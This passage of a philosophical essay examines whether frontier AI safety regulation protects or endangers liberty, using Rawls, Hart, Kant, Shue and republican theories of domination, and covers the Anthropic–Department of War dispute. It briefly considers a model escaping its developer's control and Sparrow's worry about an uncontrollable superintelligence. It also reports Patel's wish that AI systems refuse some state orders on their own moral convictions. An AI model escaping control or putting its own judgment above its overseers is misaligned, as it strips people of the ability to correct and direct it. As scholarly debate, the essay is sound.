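5. The state may limit a less central freedom in order to secure more central ones.

If all five are true, the state may impose the rule and can honestly tell the developer that it is doing so to protect liberty.

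Premises 2 and 3 are mainly empirical. Biologists, security researchers and model testers can supply evidence about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic and whether a test would reveal this. But applying the word "credibly" also requires a moral judgment about how likely a threat must be before the state acts on it. Premises 4 and 5 are philosophical, though applying them also requires some facts. For example, a permanent ban limits the freedom to sell a model far more than a two-week test does.

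Premise 1 is strictly true only of the dead, since a prisoner can still pray and people under a dictatorship may choose their own jobs and spouses. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to name the liberties at stake. For instance, a surveillance system that identified everyone at a protest would threaten freedom of assembly, but probably not freedom to marry. Supporters also have to show that no milder rule would work as well, and that the officials who enforce the rule would not threaten the same liberties.

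Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, come close to this argument, but they argue from rights in general and only partly from liberty. They would require AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from harmful interference, and they suggest starting with widely accepted ones such as the right to life. An AI system would predict which of its possible actions a designated court or similar body would judge to violate these rights, and discard them before acting. The proposal leaves out positive rights, such as a right to education, because the state is the natural body to fulfil them. But it includes the protection of property, so it covers losses that leave everyone's basic liberties intact.

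Opponents of strict rules appeal to freedom too. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, points out that OpenAI, in its economic blueprint of January 2025, promised that simple, predictable rules would bring "greater freedom for everyone" and wanted developers and users to be free to direct its tools as they see fit. Fourie criticizes regulators, especially in the EU, for concentrating on the risks of AI systems and neglecting the capabilities and opportunities these systems could give people. This bears on premise 4, because a legislature that compares freedoms should count the freedom a blind man gains when a model lets him read his own post.

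### When may one liberty limit another?

Premises 4 and 5 assume that some freedoms rank above others, and Rawls's priority of liberty is the best-known account of such a ranking. *A Theory of Justice* contains two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties, and the second governs social and economic inequality. Rawls put them in "lexical order", like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. As a result, "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty" (quoted in Pomona College's *Rawls on Liberty*, 2015), and a society may pursue prosperity only in ways that leave the basic liberties secure.

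In his later lecture, Rawls gave the basic liberties "an absolute weight" against reasons of public good. A state may not take the vote from a group to keep its members from blocking policies that promote growth, or adopt a discriminatory draft in wartime even if it is the least disruptive way to raise an army. The rule applies even when the people who would gain are the ones who would lose the liberty, so a majority could not justly exchange everyone's free speech for higher incomes.

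On Rawls's view, frontier training is not a basic liberty, so the argument that a restriction protects liberty matters most when a safety rule also affects a basic liberty. For example, if a ban on publishing model weights hindered scientific discussion, only a threat to other basic liberties could justify that effect.

The priority of liberty also helps supporters of safety rules answer the objection that the rules slow economic growth. If a model threatened free elections or personal security, Rawls would not accept the wealth it might create as a reason to leave citizens exposed. He expected the state to secure the basic liberties against private parties as well as to respect them itself. He counted slavery and serfdom as violations of the liberty of the person, and most slave owners were private citizens.

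The priority of liberty allows the state to regulate a basic liberty as long as it protects the liberty's central range. Which cases belong to that range depends on the liberty's "significance", Rawls's term for how much people need it to judge whether their society's institutions are just and to decide how to live. Criticising the government is central to free speech, while libelling a private person falls outside the central range because it contributes nothing to public judgement and wrongs the victim. A rule that makes models refuse to explain how to grow anthrax leaves the central range intact, but a rule that forbade them to explain the case for revolution would restrict it. Rawls thought the state could punish revolutionary advocacy only if the speaker meant to incite imminent lawless force and was likely to succeed.

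Rawls held that rules regulating political speech to keep elections fair must meet three conditions. They must not restrict content, they must not place an undue burden on any political group, and they must be a rational way to achieve their aim. He thought a rule became unreasonable once a considerably less restrictive rule that worked equally well was known and available. He did not require the least restrictive rule possible, since nobody can know what that is. Suppose a state tried to stop terrorists from learning about viruses by requiring everyone to show identification before using any chatbot. The rule would deter dissidents and others with reason to fear identification from getting help with political writing. Checking only people who ask for advanced help with virology would probably prevent as many attacks, so by Rawls's standard the general rule would be unreasonable.

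Rawls also observed that anyone who claims a larger liberty has to grant the same to everyone else, which limits how far basic liberties can extend. If everyone had a right to use any public square at any time, nobody could hold a meeting. A person might want the freedom to have AI agents post a million political messages a day. If everyone had that freedom, few people would ever read a message from another human, so citizens who value free speech have a reason to accept a limit.

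### Hart's objections

H. L. A. Hart's *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973) argued that the state often has good reasons to limit liberty that have nothing to do with liberty. The law punishes libel and gross invasions of privacy, and it restricts car use to protect the environment. Hart thought people generally accept such laws as trading some liberty for protection from harm or from the loss of amenities they value.

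Much of the harm that AI does doesn't take away anyone's liberty. If a swindler uses Quill, the business-letter model from an earlier section, to take $300 from a pensioner, the pensioner is poorer and probably upset, but she can still vote, worship and speak her mind. Even the billion dollars of property damage in New York's definition might fall entirely on a few insurance companies. A defender of the protective argument could answer that money gives people options, so losing money means losing liberty. But then almost every loss would be a loss of liberty, and a rule allowing restrictions only to protect liberty would rule out almost none.

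Hart's point applies even to some deaths. Suppose an engineered virus killed only newborn babies. Few laws would be easier to defend than one preventing its release, yet newborns exercise hardly any liberties. The virus would take away the liberties they would have exercised later, but that is an oddly indirect explanation of why killing a baby is wrong. Protecting liberty is a reason to prevent mass death, though probably not the main one.

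Hart also attacked the idea of measuring liberty by its extent. Rawls's original first principle, in Pomona College's text, entitles each person to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties". Rawls had illustrated it with rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like so that everyone can be heard. Hart replied that people accept these rules because they value being heard more than being able to interrupt, not because they have worked out that the rules give them more freedom. Comparing amounts of freedom helps even less when a landowner's right to exclude strangers conflicts with a walker's freedom to cross the land.

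In a dispute about publishing model weights, counting the people affected, or the occasions on which each freedom matters, would not help a legislature decide which freedom to prefer. A few thousand researchers might use the weights every day, while publication might slightly raise everyone's chance of dying in an attack.

Rawls accepted this criticism. He replaced "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties with "a fully adequate scheme" and denied that such a scheme maximises anything. He argued that people's two moral powers cannot both be maximised at once, and that maximising even one would be absurd, since it might mean increasing the number of times people affirm their view of a good life. In his view, the state should instead guarantee everyone the conditions for developing these powers adequately and using them fully, and should compare the significance of liberties when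 they conflict.

This revision handles the dispute over weights much better than a comparison of size would. A paper on a training method is more significant than weights that let anyone run a model capable of designing viruses, especially if independent scientists can study the model under supervision. A legislature can therefore protect the paper and control the weights.

The revision is less helpful when both liberties are highly significant. Suppose a state requires everyone who publishes AI-written political messages to register, to stop foreign governments from secretly flooding an election with them. Anonymity protects political speech and a fair election protects everyone's political liberties, and both help citizens judge their institutions. Rawls would ask which arrangement best serves the rational interests of a representative equal citizen, and two honest legislators could give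 different answers. This criterion is weaker than the one Hart was asking for, but it would at least have them discuss what the liberties are for.

Rawls's reply to the objection about pain and harm depends on his short list of basic liberties. He conceded that he had sometimes written as though liberty in general had priority, when he meant only the listed liberties. Most laws against causing pain, fraud or pollution limit freedoms that are not on the list, so the state can justify them without showing a threat to liberty. Libel is harder for him because it is speech. He excluded it from protection because he considered it a private wrong with no significance for public debate. Hart could answer that the wrong is damage to someone's reputation, so the law still restricts liberty to protect something else.

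Rawls's answer saves his theory, but it does not allow every AI safety rule to be defended as a protection of liberty. The protective argument fits rules against engineered epidemics, coercive surveillance and the seizure of a government. It also covers rules against serious injury, because Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the integrity of the person. Rules that mainly prevent fraud or damage to property need another justification, and Rawls's view allows one.

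### Kant and the hindering of a hindrance

Immanuel Kant's defence of coercion does not require ranking liberties. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argued that if some use of freedom hinders other people's freedom under universal laws, coercion that hinders that use is consistent with freedom. When the police break open a kidnapper's cellar, they frustrate his plans but take away nothing he had a right to keep, so nobody has to calculate whether the victim gains more freedom than the kidnapper loses.

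Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) explains the idea of freedom behind this argument. For Ripstein's Kant, a person is free when she alone decides what to do with her body and property. Other people violate her freedom when they use or damage either without her consent. Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a violation. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines a stranger who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves no trace. The stranger does you no harm, but he wrongs you by using your home for his own purposes. In contrast, a company that wins all of a rival's customers may ruin the rival without wronging it, because the customers were never its property.

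On this account, the state could tell a developer who objected to a safety test that if releasing the model would wrong other people, the developer had no right to release it, so the test takes away nothing it was entitled to. But this reply assumes that the developer is hindering someone's freedom. The kidnapper has already locked the door, while a company that trains a model in its own data centre has touched nobody's body or property. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company will never have wronged anyone.

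One possible answer is that exposing people to danger already wrongs them. According to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, many philosophers believe that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed. If they are right, a developer who releases a model that could help start an epidemic wrongs people on the day of the release, whether or not anyone falls ill. But driving also exposes people to danger, so a Kantian would still face much the same problem that Nozick could not solve, and would need to explain which risks everyone could impose on everyone else under a universal law.

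Kant's own theory suggests a better answer. He thought people who live near one another may require each other to live under public laws, even before anyone attacks, because without a common authority none of them has any assurance that the others will respect what is theirs. Frontier AI puts strangers in a similar position. People outside the company cannot inspect a developer's model, and the developer's sincere belief that it is safe gives them no assurance, but a test under public rules could. On this argument, the state may require testing, inspection and incident reports from a developer that has done nothing wrong, just as it may require careful drivers to have their brakes checked.

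Kant was explaining why a state is needed, so applying his argument to product safety goes beyond his text. The argument also has limits. The assurance must concern people's rights, so the argument cannot support a cap on model size that exists to protect jobs. The rules must also apply equally to everyone in the same position, which excludes a safety test designed to target one company the government dislikes. Kant's principle does not specify how much assurance is enough. No test could prove that a model will never hurt anyone, so a state that demanded such proof would in effect forbid all new models.

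If a model escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital, no person would have chosen to attack the patients. Only persons can wrong each other in Kant's sense, so the wrong would have to lie in the developer's decision to run a system it could not control. That is a good reason to direct safety rules at developers and to apply them before a model escapes.

### Shue on security and other rights

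Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about world poverty and American foreign policy, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people need certain rights in order to enjoy any others. Shue called these rights basic. His clearest example is physical security, meaning freedom from murder, torture, rape and assault. A right to attend a demonstration is of little use to someone who expects to be beaten for going. Sacrificing basic rights to promote other rights would therefore be self-defeating.

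Shue's argument is a more careful version of premise 1. He needed to claim only that people need security to enjoy religion or speech, not that security is more valuable than they are. He also counted subsistence and some liberties, including political participation, as basic rights. A government therefore cannot use his argument to justify abolishing elections for the sake of safety, because citizens without a say in government would have security only as long as their rulers chose to provide it.

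Shue's theory applies more easily than Kant's to a developer who has wronged nobody. In his view, a right entitles people to social guarantees against "standard threats", which are ordinary and serious dangers that a society can do something about. A guarantee has to exist before the threat materialises, and it has to cover more than deliberate attacks. Shue described a landowner in a poor village who contracts to grow flowers for export where he used to grow black beans. He needs fewer workers, the price of beans rises, and poor children go hungry, although nobody has stolen anything or assaulted anyone. Shue thought society owed people protection against foreseeable results of this kind. A company that releases a model for ordinary customers, knowing that a few of them could use it to attack hospitals, is in some ways like the landowner. The state may have to limit what the company does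 even if its intentions are innocent.

Cyberattacks on hospitals are already common, so they easily qualify as a standard threat. An AI system that kills everyone is not an ordinary danger in this sense. But it would be strange to protect people from familiar methods of murder and not from a new one, and Shue was mainly concerned with dangers that institutions can realistically prevent. Whether this danger is serious enough to need a guarantee depends mostly on the evidence for premise 2.

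The weak point in applying Shue's theory to AI is that people can enjoy their rights without perfect security. Someone who has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an engineered epidemic this year can still vote, pray and publish. If the state halved that risk, she would be safer, but she would gain no right that she could not already enjoy. Shue's argument explains why everyone needs a decent level of security, but it does not show that every further increase should take priority over every other freedom.

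His argument is also strongest when someone threatens people *because* they exercise a right. A government that used AI to find and arrest its critics would make free speech useless to them. An epidemic would threaten people whether or not they spoke out. It would take away people's rights by killing them, but the risk alone would leave most of their freedoms intact.

### A one-in-a-billion threat

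Giving basic liberties absolute priority creates a further difficulty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year that Quill will lead to the loss of every basic liberty, perhaps by killing everyone. Its customers value Quill at $500 million a year, but writing letters more quickly is a lesser freedom. If no amount of a lesser freedom can justify a threat to the basic ones, the state should ban Quill. By the same reasoning, it should ban spreadsheets, printers and chemistry textbooks, because nobody can prove that they are perfectly safe.

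An absolute right not to be killed faces the same difficulty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the difficulty to any theory on which some reasons always outweigh others, however much of the lesser good is at stake. Giving the higher reason priority only when it certainly applies does not help, because the results of real choices are almost never certain, so the reason would hardly ever affect a decision.

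Giving the loss of basic liberties infinite weight makes matters worse. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a deadly disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second 1% and the third one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of death is infinitely bad too, because a fraction of infinity is still infinite, and so the three drugs come out as equally bad.

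Scoring outcomes on separate scales can avoid this result. Smith takes this idea from Chad Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority as a guide to risky choices. The doctor first compares the chances of death and considers lesser matters only if those chances are equal. That leads her to the right drug, but it is not enough to save Quill from a ban. Banning Quill might also carry a tiny risk, for example because a government with the power to ban letter-writing software is slightly more likely to become a dictatorship. Officials would then have to decide which of two tiny risks was larger, though nobody could measure either, and the interests of Quill's customers would never count.

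#### A probability threshold

The state could ignore any threat to the basic liberties whose probability is below a fixed threshold and give absolute priority to preventing more probable ones. If the threshold were one in a million a year, Quill could stay on the market.

Small risks can add up to more than a threshold allows. Suppose a regulator reviews two models, each with a 0.6-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. Each risk is below the threshold, so the regulator approves both models. But together they create a risk of about 1.2 in a million, which is above it. Huemer argues that if each of two actions is permissible whether or not one performs the other, it should be permissible to perform both, and a threshold violates this principle. His main example is criminal punishment. Even if it is always wrong to punish the innocent, a court might convict anyone whose guilt is 99% certain.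 But if courts convict 1,000 people on that standard, about ten of those punished can be expected to be innocent.

For AI, the flaw would also let developers evade the rule by dividing one risky product into several that each fall below the threshold. The regulator could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total risk from all models, but the first companies in the market might then use up the whole allowance and shut out a start-up with a safer model.

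Smith would let people ignore some risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. An abnormal event is roughly one that would call for a special explanation. If a thoroughly tested model on well-guarded computers helped cause an epidemic, people would want to know what had gone wrong. If an untested model did so, there might be little to explain. This fits the common view that developers should take proper precautions but need not worry about every remaining risk. But a lottery win needs no special explanation, however unlikely it was, so on Smith's account people might have to take an extremely improbable threat seriously if it depended on pure chance. Experts may also disagree about how a model normally behaves, because frontier AI is new.

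#### Expected loss

A legislature could instead go by expected deaths, as in the earlier example of Vector, the science model. A one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 8.2 expected deaths a year. Banning Quill would cost its users about $61 million for each expected death prevented, which most governments would consider too much. A two-week test that halved the risk would cost about $19 million, or less than $5 million for each expected death prevented in the first year, which many would accept. This method gives sensible answers in both cases and adds up small risks correctly.

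But the method gives up the priority of liberty. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of killing everyone would count as a loss of $820 trillion, and a profitable enough technology could justify that risk. To account for threats such as a permanent dictatorship, a legislature would also have to put a price on self-government. Rawls rejected this kind of weighing for political speech. He complained that Learned Hand's formula in the *Dennis* case read "like a maxim of decision theory". The formula treated free speech as one advantage to weigh among others.

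A compromise is to count each additional lesser benefit less than the one before. Smith describes a version in which one headache counts as 1, two as 1½, three as 1¾ and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if a death counts as 2, no number of headaches can outweigh it. A legislature might similarly cap the total value of commercial gains from AI at 1 and count the loss of all basic liberties as 1,000. No profit could then justify a risk of that loss above one in 1,000, but large gains could justify smaller risks, and Quill would easily pass. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. If ten million customers lost access to a model, the last one's loss would count for almost nothing, merely because so many others had lost access too.

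#### Priority only against serious threats

The remaining repair applies the priority of liberty only to threats that leave people without adequate security. This fits Rawls's revised theory well, because Rawls denied that a just scheme maximises anything. The state must guarantee the conditions in which people can develop and use their moral powers "over a complete life", but it does not have to remove every tiny chance of losing a liberty.

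The reference to a complete life gives a rough way to judge AI risks. If the risk of losing every basic liberty is 1% a year, a person has only about a one in two chance of avoiding that loss for 70 years. That is not adequate security, and no economic benefit should persuade a Rawlsian to accept it. A one-in-a-billion annual risk adds up to about seven in 100 million over the same period, which makes no real difference to anyone's life. The state could still require Quill's developer to take cheap precautions, but it would have to weigh their benefits against their costs in the ordinary way.

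Under this repair, "serious" has no sharp boundary. An annual risk of one in 1,000 becomes about 7% over 70 years, and one in 10,000 becomes about 0.7%. People could reasonably disagree about whether citizens who face such risks are adequately secure, and Rawls's theory contains no formula for settling the question.

How serious the threat must be also depends on what the state proposes to limit. Rawls would allow restrictions on the content of political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions cannot work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. He did not think the United States had ever faced one, even during the Civil War, when it still held elections. A mandatory two-week test of a commercial product restricts liberty far less, so a legislature need not wait for a crisis to impose it. A 0.7% chance of losing every basic liberty could well justify the test,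 but it would not justify banning arguments against it.

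## Do safety rules reduce arbitrary power or move it to the state?

A government with the power to order a two-week safety test could abuse it, for instance by repeatedly finding fault with a model that criticises the president. An honest official could enforce the same statute, so citizens cannot judge how free they are under it from its purpose alone. Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) ask who holds power over whom, and what stops the holder, whether a regulator or a company, from using it as they like.

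### Why a kind master still dominates

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define non-domination for a single choice. A person is free to do something, or not to do it, to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in the choice. Interference includes blocking an option, penalising it, making threats about it or lying about it. On this definition, a kindly master's slave is unfree because he can do as he pleases only while the master stays well disposed. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit described the Roman version of the example, in which the slave easily outwits his gullible master but is still unfree because he has a master.

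Lovett and Pettit say that they do take probability into account. They want it to be as likely as possible that nobody interferes with a slave even if the master turns cruel. A slave with a reliably gentle master is in little danger, but the master's gentleness gives no protection if he changes. Complete protection is impossible, so they offer a rough standard, the "eyeball test". People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere.

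Laws interfere with people too, but interference does not dominate someone who controls it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives an example while summarising Pettit's theory. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only with a day's notice. When she refuses to return it at once, she interferes with him on his own instructions. In Pettit's later work, power is arbitrary when the people subject to it lack such control.

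In Pettit's theory, citizens control the state together rather than individually. They have an equal share of influence over government and are ready to protest, disobey and, in the last resort, rebel if it stops responding to them. Pettit also wanted individuals to be able to contest particular decisions effectively, but not to veto them. If a company's owners had the same say as other citizens in making a safety law, and the company had a fair hearing before it paid a fine, losing the argument does not make them dominated.

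Lovett and Pettit's list of basic liberties is longer than Rawls's and includes ownership and exchange. A developer whose business an official can close at will therefore has a stronger complaint under their theory than under his. But they limit basic liberties to choices that everyone can make at the same time. This excludes releasing a model that might start an epidemic, because eight billion people could not all be free to do so.

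### Developers who decide alone

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit by one of the cars, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a beta test. The cars injured none of the protesters, but in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the tests wronged the residents anyway, because their safety depended on the will of people they could not control.

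Maheshwari and Nyholm take two conditions for arbitrary power from Pettit: the powerful party can interfere *at will* (whenever it likes) and *with impunity* (without facing a significant penalty or having to justify itself). Both conditions seemed to hold in Chandler. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

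On this account, even a frontier developer with an excellent safety record can dominate the public. Suppose a company spends millions of dollars on tests that no law requires. It might drop them next month if a rival were about to launch, and the people who could die as a result would have no way to object. They depend on the company much as the slave depends on his gentle master. They also cannot leave, unlike the swimmer in Maheshwari and Nyholm's example, who can leave a coach she distrusts.

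Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people may remain dominated even after they receive compensation. Soares's apocalypse insurance would therefore leave the developer in charge even if it paid everyone in full. Maheshwari and Nyholm prefer to give the people at risk a role in the decision, a way to contest it, and institutions that can check whoever makes it.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's account may include too much. Drivers and frisbee players also expose strangers to risks without asking, and it would be odd to call them masters. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that any domination in these cases is a reason against the activity, which its benefits often outweigh. This answer relies on weighing harms and benefits, which many people hoped a theory of freedom would avoid. A better answer, at least for driving, may be that drivers do not impose risks at will and with impunity, because they need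 a licence, must obey speed limits and may go to prison for recklessness. A developer under no comparable rules can impose risks in that way.

Another difficulty is that a company that hopes its model is harmless is not trying to interfere with anyone. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes an early definition from Pettit, in which unjust interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options. Maheshwari and Nyholm also include negligence and recklessness, because a risky car replaces the option of walking safely with the option of walking less safely. This stretches Pettit's definition, though perhaps not far. The company does not intend an accident, but it decides to release the model knowing that this exposes other people to risk.

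Hamilton's examples involve products already in everyday use. A man shopping online for an engagement ring has to hide his browsing in case targeted advertisements spoil the surprise. He adjusts his behaviour to the algorithm even though it has not interfered with him. Hamilton adds that technology executives can influence elections in countries whose voters cannot hold them to account, and that their companies change products faster than governments can respond.

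Other writers think automation could reduce domination. As Hamilton reports, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that a program has no will of its own and no bad moods, so a citizen may be freer under it than under an official with discretion. But they accept that a bank's customers must be able to challenge a program's decision about a loan, because otherwise the program merely carries out the will of the people who made it.

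### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Much AI safety research tries to ensure that a system far more intelligent than humans would still care about them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if this research succeeded, because they would be like pets with a kind owner. He is responding to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets.

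Even if a friendly system asked people what they wanted and then did it, Sparrow holds that this would protect their freedom only if they could stop the system when they disagreed. A superintelligence is usually assumed to be capable of defeating any such attempt. Humans would be safe from domination only if the system were incapable of forming the desire to harm them. A guarantee that it will never want to would not be enough, since it could still harm them if it wanted to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a system incapable of that desire, or that it would still count as an agent. Its fixed idea of human interests might also be wrong.

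Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. No safety test could satisfy him, because testing how a model behaves towards people is like inquiring into a master's character, and he objects to having a master at all. His argument therefore supports a ban much better than it supports mandatory testing. It also does not apply to models that people can still switch off, and Sparrow has no settled view of how likely superintelligence is. He allows that humanity might sometimes be right to accept a kind master in return for great benefits, as long as it recognises what it is giving up.

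### Can anyone be free of domination?

Thomas Simpson thinks no one can attain Pettit's ideal. He imagines a slave with three masters, none strong enough alone to interfere with him, though any two could do so together. If one master is ready to interfere and the others are kind, the slave clearly depends on both of the kind ones. If all three are kind, he is less likely to suffer, but he still does as he likes only because no two of them have decided to join forces.

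Everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Even if all his neighbours have sincerely given up their belief in caste, only their good will stops them from forming a mob, and Pettit does not count a master's good will as protection. Pettit also cannot reply that an unorganised crowd has no real power, because his theory relies on an unorganised people to resist a bad government. So each citizen seems to be at the mercy of the state or, if the people are strong enough to resist it, of the people.

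Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has power over someone only if it is in a position to act. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Two of them may even want to, but neither knows about the other's wish, they have no plan, and asking around would be risky in a reasonably healthy society. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could all know that they would support one another in throwing out a Black customer, so they dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee. The people as a whole can likewise be ready to defend democracy, because everyone expects protesters to find support, without being ready to attack a random neighbour.

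This is convincing about the jogger but less so about small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear a few masters because they could team up so easily, but deny that he is dominated until the masters are able to act together. Frontier AI belongs to a few companies that already deal with one another and with a few governments, so the public's position is closer to that of the slave with three masters than to the jogger's. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) considers the protection that republican freedom requires too vaguely defined to settle whether anyone could attain it. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue. If he is right, no law can fully protect people from a regulator whose staff are willing to abuse their power, but a law can still affect how much damage they can do.

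### Anthropic and the Department of War

Early in 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. According to the Hoover Institution, the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it wanted the right to withdraw its service if it believed the department had broken them.

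Dwarkesh Patel described the quarrel that March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published by his AI podcast, Dwarkesh Podcast. He sided with Anthropic but took the department's position seriously. The department argued that the restriction was unnecessary because the law already prohibited mass surveillance. Patel added that an army cannot rely on a supplier who may cut it off based on the supplier's own reading of a vague clause. He asked readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink, his satellite internet service, from a Democratic administration that fought a war without Congress's approval. Patel would probably have turned down the contract too if he had been defence secretary.

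He also thought Anthropic had good reason to distrust the word "lawful". In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting the phone records of practically all Americans under a 2001 law covering records "relevant" to an investigation.

Besides turning down the contract, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep factories supplying the Korean War. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law meant to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. Contractors such as Amazon and Google would have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, according to a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion.

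The department and Anthropic each objected to something like domination, the department because its operations would depend on a company's will, and Anthropic because its business would depend on the department's. The department could have solved its problem by refusing the contract, which would not have affected Anthropic's other customers. By punishing Anthropic for its terms instead, it made the company's freedom to refuse depend on officials' good will. If only a contract clause kept an agency from watching everyone, the American public also depended on a company's continued good will. Patel expected other companies to soon offer equally capable models without such a clause, so he wanted laws that forbade the surveillance itself.

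The dispute was about a military contract, so it is only indirect evidence about safety regulation, but it gives a reason to expect officials to use broad powers for purposes far from the original ones. Because of the dispute, people who favour AI regulation but objected to the department's conduct were also accused of inconsistency. Robert Wiblin, another podcast host, replied that nobody has to be for or against all government control, because it matters how the government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose.

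### Vague terms

Patel feared that giving a regulator authority over "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk" would give a power-hungry leader a "fully loaded bazooka", because officials could interpret those terms however they wanted. They might call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, or dangerously autonomous for refusing to help prosecute political enemies.

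How serious this danger is depends on the definition. New York's definition sets fixed thresholds for casualties and property damage, so an opinion about tariffs is hard to fit into it. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 is much more worrying, because companies are not allowed to read it and so cannot dispute it.

Officials can be powerful even without an AI safety law. They pressured Anthropic with statutes about wartime factories and Chinese hardware, and in June they used export controls to take two of its models off the market. Patel concluded that nobody should give the same government a tool designed for controlling AI. But a statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now if it specified when they may stop a model and barred them from using other powers to do so. Without that bar, the statute would only add to their options.

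Patel accepted that some regulation is inevitable and could help when no company will take a costly precaution unless its rivals do. He preferred bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, together with limits on the government's own use of AI. A ban on cyberattacks leaves officials less to interpret than a duty to prevent autonomy risk. But like Mill's poison register, such a ban works mainly by deterring people, so it would not stop a model that escaped its developer's control.

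### Monitoring of computing

A state that restricts large training runs has to know who is carrying them out. Companies can report the runs themselves, as the Biden administration's 2023 order required, or inspectors can supervise the data centres. Neither method has to threaten privacy if the state learns only how much computing a company uses. But a data centre may also process users' conversations, and inspectors with enough access to verify a company's reports might be able to read those conversations. Republican theorists of liberty would object to that ability even if no inspector ever used it.

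Until recently, agencies could examine only as much of what they collected as their staff could review. Patel estimated that an inexpensive AI model could look at a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expected the cost to fall tenfold each year. The government could do this without any safety law. But a safety law that let the government collect users' conversations would give it much more to search, so the law should allow inspectors only to compute totals unless a court lets them see more.

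### Licences that protect large firms

In his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, criticised proposals for licensing and surveillance. He argued that if only governments and licensed companies could have the most powerful models, everyone else would get whatever limited version those bodies chose to offer. A rule meant to make AI safer could then dangerously concentrate power. Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models rather than who may develop them.

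His worry goes beyond the high prices and weak competition that Anderljung and Korinek hoped to prevent with subsidies and antitrust enforcement. Even if five licensed companies competed fiercely, the public would depend on them for access to AI, and they would depend on an agency for permission to operate. Each company would have a reason to please officials, perhaps by making its model less critical of the government.

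Spreading the technology widely is not a complete solution. Patel agreed that having only three leading companies gives the government an easy target. But if many companies had equally capable models, or anyone could download one, officials who met a refusal could use another model. Open release also leaves people dependent on the good will of every stranger who downloads the weights. This hardly matters for a model that writes letters, but if a model can help design a virus, depending on a few licensed companies may be less dangerous.

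### State monopoly

For a republican, the greatest danger is a state that keeps the most capable AI for itself. Pettit's theory relies on citizens who are prepared to resist, and resistance often succeeds because some of the government's people refuse to suppress it. Patel recalled that East German border guards did not fire on the crowds when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, whereas an army of perfectly obedient AI systems would have. He therefore wanted models to have some moral convictions of their own, although he admitted that what one person considers virtue another may consider misalignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise treats the balance of power between state and society as a separate policy problem in an essay that accompanied a proposal for a law on testing frontier models.

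Dean Ball believes that a narrow safety law could help prevent a monopoly. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he describes himself as mostly libertarian on policy and opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, but he makes an exception for rules against catastrophic misuse. He does so partly because, much as Soares argues, a company has too little incentive to prevent damage it could never pay for, and partly because national defence is among the main reasons for having a state.

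Ball's most distinctive reason is that he expects security agencies to try to keep frontier models for themselves and a few favoured users once they understand what the models can do. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will at best delay this. He would rather give the state a defined and limited role now, with private institutions between it and the companies. He borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase for the aim, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

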